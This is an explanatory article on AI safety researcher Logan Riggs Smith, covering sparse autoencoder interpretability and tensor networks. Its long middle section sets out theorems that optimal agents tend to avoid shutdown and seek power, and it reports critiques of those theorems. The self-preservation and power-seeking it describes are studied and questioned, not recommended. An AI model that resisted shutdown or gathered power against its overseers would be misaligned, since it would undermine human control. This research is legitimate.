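# Logan Riggs Smith on power-seeking theorems and sparse autoencoder features

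## Logan Riggs Smith's research and the ideas behind it

Logan Riggs Smith is an AI safety researcher who works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained neural networks run internally. The researcher Neel Nanda, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), compared the field to turning a compiled program back into its source code. Riggs Smith also publishes as Logan Smith and Logan Riggs, and he posts as elriggs on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers share results before or instead of writing a paper.

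Riggs Smith co-authored a 2021 paper of theorems about power-seeking and one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders in language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds another network's internal state from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Since about 2025 he has worked on tensor networks, an architecture that researchers can analyse directly from its weights, the numbers learned during training. His stated goal is ambitious mechanistic interpretability, a full account of how a network computes its outputs. On the funding site Manifund, he writes that he has pursued this goal since 2023, and he calls his current work "one of the most underrated research directions".

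### From power-seeking to tensor networks

The first of these papers, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proved that in many environments most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open. It does not examine the inside of neural networks. The paper first circulated in 2019 and was published in 2021. Riggs Smith was the second of five authors and gave Mississippi State University as his affiliation.

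By 2023 Riggs Smith had moved to interpretability, after writing to Lee Sharkey about Sharkey's new work on sparse autoencoders. The message led to a paper with Sharkey and Hoagy Cunningham, whom Sharkey was mentoring at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Riggs Smith posted results as they came. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he examined one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Its sequel, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, raised the count to more than 3,000 at a different point in the same model. The paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), came out in 2023 and appeared at the ICLR conference the next year.

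It is safer to call the paper one of the first on SAEs, although Riggs Smith calls it "the first SAE paper" on Manifund. Sharkey had already published interim results, and a group led by Zeyu Yun had earlier fitted sparse dictionaries to transformer activations with a different algorithm. Aidan Ewart, another co-author, discusses Yun's method in a section of *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, a list of open problems that the team published after four months on the project. Riggs Smith wrote most of the rest and ended the list by inviting readers to join the work on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group.

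In 2024 he and his co-authors Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark studied what sparse autoencoders fail to capture. By then he listed himself as an independent researcher.

The tensor work also began with someone else's post, this one by Thomas Dooms about a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Riggs Smith left a comment, and a year later he contacted Dooms about interpreting networks from their weights. The two now work together. Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) funded Riggs Smith while he ran the experiments in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026). When a reader asked why he had set up his layers in a particular way, he answered that he was just building on the work of Dooms and colleagues. In May 2026 he and Dooms shared senior authorship of *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method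 for comparing two such networks.

In July 2026 Riggs Smith wrote that he works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Hiring* that they founded it to increase the number of talented researchers working on AI risk, starting with student groups at Harvard and MIT. The nonprofit runs research fellowships, and in a 2026 job advert, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, it sought managers to oversee fellows and give feedback on their projects. Riggs Smith mentions fellows and mentees but doesn't give his job title.

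### What he concludes about publishing on LessWrong

He wrote in July 2026 because CBAI was considering whether to push its fellows to publish on LessWrong or X, and he wanted other people's experiences as well as his own, which had been good. Writing a post forces him to work out a clear explanation, which he can reuse in conversation, on posters and in papers. He has also contacted more than ten researchers because of their posts, and three interpretability start-ups have contacted him because of his, though none suited him.

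He finds that most of the good ideas come from half-hour calls or talking in person. Comments on his posts have given him interesting ideas but nothing decisive. For example, a reader of his tensor-network post pointed out that softmax, a function he had removed, could go back into a tensor network if one changed the underlying rules of arithmetic. He called it "a really cool connection" but kept the ordinary arithmetic because the linear algebra he relies on needs it.

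Riggs Smith's two best examples are good evidence for writing to people whose work one has read, though they come from one person's experience. They are weaker evidence for publishing on LessWrong, because in both cases the other researcher had published and Riggs Smith was the reader who got in touch. He already knew Sharkey slightly, from the online AI Safety Camp and one later call, but he thinks Sharkey would have answered a stranger too. Replies to his post were also mixed. One researcher had received no technical advice on LessWrong, only questions and messages about how someone had used the work, but had got technical advice on X after a collaborator posted there. Someone also said that people writing papers are tempted to leave out informal intuitions, which may turn out to matter.

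In undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riggs also favoured a dedicated AI safety conference without official proceedings, so that authors could present work there and still submit it to a large venue such as NeurIPS. He thought the networking and the spread of ideas would justify the conference.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

The power-seeking theorems concern a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy picks one action for each state.

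Suppose an agent stands at a fork worth 0. The left path leads to a room worth 3, where the agent spends one step before it enters a dead end worth 0 forever. The right path leads through a corridor worth 0 to a room worth 1, where the agent can stay forever. "Go left" and "go right and stay" are two possible policies.

Which is better depends on how much the future counts. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 (Turner and colleagues use the term "discount rate"), shrinks a reward t steps away by a factor of γᵗ. The total for a path is therefore

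R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Going left earns 3γ, and going right earns γ² + γ³ + …, which sums to γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 the totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so left is better. At γ = 0.9 they are 2.7 and 8.1, so right is better. Right becomes better once γ exceeds 0.75.

An optimal policy earns the highest achievable total under a given reward function. It depends on γ, as the fork shows, and on the rewards. If the far room is worth 0, going left is best whatever the value of γ. Turner and colleagues vary both and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

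### Inside a transformer

The rest of Riggs Smith's work is about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. For example, if the vectors had two numbers, a token might start as (1, 0). If an attention layer then adds (0, 2) and an MLP layer adds (0.5, −1), the next layer receives (1.5, 1).

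Every vector the network computes along the way is an activation. Real activations are much longer. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token, and the middle of each MLP layer has 2,048.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each token produces three vectors, called its query, key and value. The layer scores an earlier token by multiplying its key with the current token's query, number by number, and adding up the results. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. In "the cat slept because it", if "cat" scores 1.1 and "slept" scores 0 for the token "it", and the other tokens are ignored, the weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. The layer then adds a blend of the two values to the residual stream at "it", with three quarters coming from the value of "cat".

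An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. In its simplest form it is a linear map, then a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero, then a second linear map. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. For example, given an input (a, b), two neurons can compute a − b and b − a. For (3, 1) they give 2 and −2, ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and the second linear map adds them to get 2. This is the distance between a and b, which no linear map can compute.

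ReLU makes such a layer useful but also hard to understand from its weights, because the input determines which neurons are set to zero. Riggs Smith ran into this during the autoencoder project, when he wanted to connect his dictionary for the residual stream to his dictionary for the MLP neurons using the weights alone. He explained in an Alignment Forum comment that he could not simply multiply one set through the weight matrix to find the other, because there was a nonlinearity between them. Tensor networks avoid the problem by using only multiplication and addition.

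### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space. The feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. In his post on Pythia-70M, Riggs Smith broke down the activation at the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w" into 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name.

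Another feature in the same layer responded to dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. It reached a strength of 5 on one such sign and only 0.14 on the sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". Adding the word "sold" to the text immediately reduced its strength. Riggs Smith counted somewhere between 3 and 80 neurons contributing to this feature, perhaps several hundred, depending on where he set the threshold.

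One neuron can also take part in many features. Huben and colleagues call neurons polysemantic when they are active in several unrelated contexts. Neurons are therefore a poor unit for explaining a network. For example, if a neuron is active on both German text and closing brackets, a high value does not show which is present.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions. Two neurons span a plane, and a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three features can still fit if they point 120 degrees apart:

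f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's strength is measured by the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on each of the others. Those unwanted readings are the interference, and ReLU can remove some of it.

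| Strengths of f₁, f₂, f₃ | Activation | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, both readings fall by half, and if one is weak enough it disappears. When all three are active, the directions cancel. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also produces polysemantic neurons. The first neuron's value is −0.5 whether f₂ or f₃ is active, so that value alone is not enough to tell them apart.

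Small trained networks do learn arrangements of this kind. In the toy examples in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, two neurons represent five features as the corners of a pentagon, and three neurons represent eight as the corners of a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted. Large models are unlikely to contain such tidy shapes, but they have many more dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has 2,048 perpendicular directions and vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere only slightly. Riggs Smith expected to find 8,000 to 16,000 features in the Pythia layer with 2,048 neurons. Training a sparse autoencoder means searching for the features' directions on the assumption that only a few are active at any one token.

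## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2008 Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems with goals would try to gain power to achieve them. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019) illustrates the idea with agents that want to make paperclips, turn a webcam's pixels blue or make people look happy. These aims are unrelated, but all three agents would do better by avoiding shutdown and gaining computing resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because many final goals favour the same means.

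Alexander Turner, the first author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wrote a post that informally explains an early version of the paper. In it, he thanks Riggs Smith for spending "an enormous amount of time" on code that computes power in small environments, which saved Turner from doing many of the integrals by hand. The paper directs readers to a copy of the code on Riggs Smith's GitHub.

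### A measure of power

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The agent can see the whole state, and what can happen next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. Turner and colleagues define the environment without the reward function R so they can vary R while keeping everything else fixed.

Take a fork with two corridors. The left corridor leads to room A, and the right corridor leads to a choice between rooms B and C. An agent that enters a room stays there forever, which makes each room a terminal state. The right corridor seems to offer more power, and the paper measures this with

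POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward, discounted by γ, that an optimal policy earns from state s under the reward function R. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step. For example, a reward of r at every future step adds up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

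Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the left corridor the agent can only go to A, so POWER is A's expected reward, 1/2. In the right corridor it takes the better of B and C. Both rewards fall below x with probability x², so the expected maximum is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With n rooms to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

An action seeks POWER compared with another action if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. Going right therefore seeks POWER compared with going left. An action that seeks POWER is not necessarily optimal. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with access to three outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to a state with access to only two of them and a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is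 a detour for most reward functions.

### Most reward functions

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. The version of the paper that Turner's post explains needed a similar assumption, that rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state. The 2021 version dropped that assumption. Any reward function, however lopsided, has an orbit, which is the set of all functions made by shuffling which states get which rewards.

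For example, put rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in the three rooms, and ignore the corridors for now:

| Rewards in A, B, C | Best direction | After swapping A and B | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | left | 1, 3, 2 | right |
| 3, 2, 1 | left | 2, 3, 1 | right |
| 1, 3, 2 | right | 3, 1, 2 | left |
| 2, 3, 1 | right | 3, 2, 1 | left |
| 1, 2, 3 | right | 2, 1, 3 | right |
| 2, 1, 3 | right | 1, 2, 3 | right |

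Right is best in 4 of the 6 placements. Left can never have a majority because the swap turns every placement that favours left into a different one that favours right. The last two rows are additional placements that favour right, which exist because the right corridor has an extra room.

The full orbit also shuffles the rewards of the start and the corridors, but those rewards don't matter if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. In that case, if all six states have different rewards, going right is best in 480 of the 720 placements, which is again two thirds.

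Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥most f₂ when, in every orbit, f₁ is greater than f₂ at least as often as it is smaller. This is weaker than "most" in ordinary speech, since an even split is enough and ties are ignored. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions. The orbit of a distribution contains every distribution produced by shuffling which state gets which rewards.

### Keeping options open

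The first main theorem compares everything an agent can do after one action with everything it can do after another. Each policy has a visit distribution, which lists how often the agent visits each state, discounting later visits. For the policy that goes right and enters B, the list has 1 for the start, γ for the right corridor and γ² + γ³ + … for B.

The theorem requires that the distributions available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left. This means that some swap of pairs of states, with all other states left alone, turns every distribution on the left into one on the right. The agent must also have no other way of reaching the states on either side. Then

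P(s, right, γ) ≥most P(s, left, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that action a is optimal in state s. A second part of the theorem gives the same result for POWER, as long as the agent cannot return to s after going left.

The fork meets these conditions. Swapping the two corridors and swapping A with B turns the only path on the left into one of the paths on the right. The path to room C has no counterpart on the left, so the reverse inequality fails when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

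This symmetry is hard to satisfy because the two sides have to match at every step. If the left corridor were missing, the agent would reach A one step sooner than B or C, and no swap could make the distributions match. The advantage of going right can then disappear. For example, an agent with γ close to 0 would compare only the reward in A with the reward in the right corridor, and if rewards are drawn uniformly, each is higher half the time.

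### Average reward, shutdown and Pac-Man

The second theorem does not require matching every step. It covers agents that maximise average reward (γ = 1), for which only the long run matters. Turner and colleagues describe the long run by the share of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution. An agent that enters B, for example, spends all of the long run there.

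Let X and X′ be two sets of these distributions. The theorem requires that X contains a copy of X′, again through a swap of states. It also requires that no state in either set appears in the other long-run outcomes worth choosing. Then

P(X, average) ≥most P(X′, average)

where P(X, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in X. In the fork, X is B and C, and X′ is A. The theorem holds with or without the left corridor.

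A corollary applies this to any single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever somewhere else, policies with the highest average reward tend not to end up in that state. For example, if a robot can idle in the middle of a room, the corollary implies that it tends not to stay there forever, though it may well cross that spot. The agent can't leave shutdown, so if policies tend not to end up there, they must tend not to enter it. The argument therefore depends on the environment representing shutdown as a terminal state.

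In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts kill the player on contact. Turner and colleagues keep these rules but allow any reward function in place of the score. They consider a position where going left leads immediately to death and a "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. For any reward function, staying alive is at least as good as dying under at least half of its permutations.

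The figure of one half is only a lower bound. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise it to three quarters for a small environment where the agent can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. The 2021 paper had left open whether more symmetries strengthen the tendency, and the 2022 paper shows that they do. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes immediate death optimal in Pac-Man.

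However, adding randomness to the game can break the proof. Suppose a ghost moves at random and the final screen shows where it was. The player can still choose to die at once on a known screen, but can no longer guarantee any other particular screen. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a mixture of possible outcomes, so the corollary does not apply. Staying alive still seems to leave more options, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is usually optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the required symmetry hard to satisfy.

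### Optimal policies and trained ones

The theorems are about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper and caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise, because researchers keep trying to bring trained policies closer to optimal.

One of their appendices shows that a state with more POWER can give an agent less control if the agent is not optimal. From one state the agent can easily reach two outcomes. From another it can reach three, but two of those each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it is left with one outcome in the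 second state and an expected reward of only 1/2.

Turner now has a more basic objection to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which is that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In May 2023 he added a note to it calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In reinforcement learning, the reward usually adjusts the network's weights during training, and the trained network need not have the reward as its goal. Turner has since added disclaimers about this to the paper too.

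Turner already had doubts about maximisation in 2021, though for a different reason. In an AXRP interview that year, he used the theorems to argue that maximising an objective is an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. He does not speak for Riggs Smith or the other co-authors in either the note or the interview.

Turner and Tadepalli's paper is the main attempt to do without the assumption of optimality. They assume retargetability instead: changing a parameter of the decision process, such as its reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. The fork shows why this is enough. Suppose an agent picks a room at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the room's reward. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, it goes left with probability 0.67 if A holds the 3, 0.24 if A holds the 2 and 0.09 if A holds the 1.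 It is therefore more likely to go right in 4 of the 6 placements. The optimal agent also goes right in 4 of the 6, as does an agent that looks for the lowest reward.

The extension also covers agents that accept any outcome that is good enough, and it no longer requires the agent to see the whole state. Under further assumptions, it applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning. This is an improvement, but it is still an empirical question whether changing a particular system's training would redirect its behaviour in the way the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that goes left regardless of its reward function, for example. Turner thinks the extension has a better chance of applying to realistic agents, but that it still makes a milder form of the same mistake about reward.

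### Permutations and probabilities

Even for optimal agents, the share of permutations that make an action likely to be optimal differs from the probability that it is optimal in practice. Suppose designers want an agent to go left, and 90% of the time they succeed in giving A the highest reward. Going right is then optimal 10% of the time. The designers use only one distribution, but the theorem counts all the ways of shuffling it. Going right is more likely to be optimal than going left in two thirds of those, so the theorem still holds.

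Turner and colleagues recognise this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that harmful incentives may still be hard to avoid.

The philosopher David Thorstad develops the point into an objection. He raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and pressed three against the 2021 paper in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of ways to rearrange the values that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him more likely to become one. Thorstad argues that an agent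 that can learn values is in a similar position if its training environment is reasonably well chosen.

This is a good objection to reading the count as a forecast, but it doesn't establish that training will produce safe values, which depends on how well the learning works. Thorstad offers some evidence elsewhere in the paper. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours for research. The refusal suggests the model can recognise the harm, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

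Thorstad also challenges how states are counted. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the first theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either agents would enter, which gives designers an easy way to contain them, or they would see that Dreamland is little different from shutdown and stay out, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

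The fork has the same weakness. Splitting A into three rooms that differ only in wall colour gives the left corridor three of the five rooms, so left becomes best in three fifths of the placements instead of one third, though nothing of substance has changed. Turner argued in 2019 that, if a single state represents deactivation, no reasonable model could have most agents accepting it. Dreamland casts doubt on the condition that deactivation is a single state. To apply the theorems to a real system, someone has to explain why the differences between states could plausibly matter to the agent's goals.

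### From POWER to power over people

Thorstad's remaining challenge is that avoiding shutdown differs from seeking control over humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires many agents to seek so much power that people would permanently lose control if they succeeded. POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to help people or save whales also has reason to seek it. Thorstad compares POWER to money, which would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law.

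Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not claim to have proved, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They write that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

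The framework makes the conjecture hard to test. In a review beneath Turner's 2019 post, the researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the framework represents the whole world as a single state with no parts, which makes it difficult to express what a resource is or how two agents compete for one. Wentworth's alternative starts from strategy games, where units and buildings come and go but a few resource counts shape what is possible much later. Agents with distant aims would therefore compete for those resources. Turner agreed with Wentworth but thought the theorems were still worth knowing even when nobody knows exactly what the environment looks like.

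More recent work uses different foundations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises power-seeking and instrumental convergence in an abstract decision-theoretic framework. Tarsney concludes that there is at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but that the claim might be of limited use in predicting what AI agents will do.

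## What sparse autoencoders find and what they miss

The power-seeking theorems leave open what any particular trained network has learned. Riggs Smith's next project was a tool for looking inside one.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x from one point in a language model and rebuilds it from a dictionary of learned directions. Huben and colleagues used a simple design:

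c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix M is one dictionary direction fᵢ, so multiplying M by x gives the dot product of the activation with each direction. The learned bias b shifts these values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The result, c, is a list of strengths, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths to produce the reconstruction x̂. For Pythia-70M's residual stream, a dictionary twice as long as x has 1,024 entries.

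Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation by mixing hundreds of entries, none of which would need to mean anything. Every direction must also have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could double their lengths and halve the strengths, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

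The penalty makes reconstructions slightly too small, a side effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose an activation is 4 times one dictionary direction. Using that entry at strength c gives a loss of (4 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 4 − α/2 instead of c = 4. Later designs reduce shrinkage by controlling the number of active entries instead of their total strength. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero.

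The loss does not determine the right value of α. When Huben and colleagues varied it, accuracy fell as sparsity rose, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

### The 2023 paper

Huben and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

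A dictionary has too many entries to check by hand, so they used an automated method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five short fragments of text on which an entry is highly active and writes a description of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the entry's strength on every token of ten other fragments, half of them highly active and half random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one about 0. These are the first five entries for layer 1, in dictionary order:

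| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

They then compared 150 entries per layer with the same number of directions from other methods. The baselines were the activation's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The autoencoder's entries scored far higher in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and barely better than the baselines in the last layer. The method also worked less well on MLP neurons, where many entries never became active.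 In one dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to score.

A readable description does not show that the model uses a feature, so the paper also tested cause and effect. In the indirect object identification task, the model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". Huben and colleagues replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", ran the model and recorded the new strengths c̄ᵢ. Then they ran the original sentence and edited its activation at each token:

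x′ = x + Σ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ)fᵢ

The sum covers only a chosen set of entries. If an entry has strength 1 in the original and 3 in the Vanessa version, the edit adds 2fᵢ. As the set grows, the model's predictions should move towards those for the Vanessa sentence. The researchers measured the remaining difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. They used an existing algorithm and 50 example sentences to rank the entries by their effect.

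At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, bringing the model's predictions within a given distance of the target took fewer and smaller edits with dictionary entries than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained with α = 0 lacked this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, the sparser dictionaries could never bring the predictions as close to the target, because they lost more of the activation. The authors expected the result to carry over to similar tasks but tested only this one.

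Riggs Smith was the team's contact for the case studies of individual features. One feature was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, as in "let's". Another was active inside brackets and made the model more likely to predict a closing bracket. The team traced its causes by removing features from the previous layer one at a time and measuring how much the bracket feature's activation fell.

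In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a similar study in which they extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, Riggs Smith joined Adam Karvonen and others in studying models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features of a position and can count how many an autoencoder finds.

There is no such answer key for language, but it is easy to measure how much an autoencoder loses. When Huben and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this rise means the reconstructions had lost a lot of information the model used.

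### The dark matter

When it announced the paper, the team suggested that either people more skilled in sparse dictionary learning would close the gap, or some features are not directions. In the second case, the worst reconstructions would be a good place to look for those features.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter". They used existing autoencoders for three much larger models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. For each activation, they computed the error vector, x − x̂, and measured how much of it a linear function of x could predict. They fitted the functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

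The errors were surprisingly predictable. In the headline result, a linear map predicts about half of the error vector, and a linear probe predicts over 90% of the variation in its squared length. Across all the autoencoders tested, the figures range from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length.

If a linear map can predict a large part of an autoencoder's error from the activation x, this suggests that the autoencoder is neglecting whole regions of activation space. Suppose x has three numbers, and the autoencoder reconstructs the first two exactly but has learned nothing about the third. Its error is always (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map predicts perfectly by keeping the third number and dropping the others. A linear map could not predict random noise unrelated to x, and it would miss much of the error from mistakes in switching entries on and off, because those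 mistakes depend on x in a nonlinear way.

The error's length is a further clue to what the error contains. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, which appear at strengths 2 and 3 when active. The squared length of the error is 4, 9 or 13, depending on whether the first, the second or both are active. The dot product of x with 2y₁ + 3y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the missing directions, gives exactly those numbers. This works because the features are perpendicular and either off or at a fixed strength. Engels and colleagues argue that it still works approximately for real features, which are nearly perpendicular and rarely active together. So if the error contains many ordinary features that the autoencoder has not learned yet, we would expect its length to be predictable.

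Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the linear map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error." At a fixed sparsity in the middle layers, the linear error shrinks as the dictionary gets larger, while the nonlinear error stays roughly constant; in other layers, the nonlinear error falls slightly. Larger autoencoders also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, making dictionaries bigger will never remove all of the error.

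They ran three more tests to see whether the split was meaningful:

- The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from x than the length of the linear error.
- A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. Its entries were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.
- Both kinds of error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

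They also tried two remedies. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best few entries for each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not its main cause. The second used reconstructions from earlier parts of the network, which predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

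The measurements are better established than the explanation for them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part consists mainly of errors the autoencoder introduces, and that the linear part contains missing features and some dense signal that no sparse dictionary can capture. They tested this by adding known amounts of noise to artificial activations. When they built the activations from real dictionary entries, their estimates correlated with the noise at 0.98 and 0.90 for the two kinds. When they used random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise, so it depends on real features resembling those autoencoders have already found.

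### Features in random networks

All of this assumes that autoencoders reveal something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption by training autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token appeared again.

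They scored 100 entries from each autoencoder with a newer automated test. The test gives a language model a description of the entry and a text with certain tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. In many settings, entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Only the control scored close to chance.

LessWrong users discussed an early version of the paper in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, where the person asking compared the result to a famous study that used a dead salmon to cast doubt on brain scans. Riggs Smith replied that researchers might have gone astray, but not for any reason given in the paper. He attributed the result to single-token features, which random networks still produce. A random network gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can learn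 a feature that is active only on, say, "file". A language model can easily describe and predict such a feature. He noted that all three random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token features. One of his own early posts, by contrast, showed a feature that tracked a token's position, which he would not expect from a random network. He added that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 and could not make sense of the random network's features that weren't single-token. He still considered the new paper a valid contribution.

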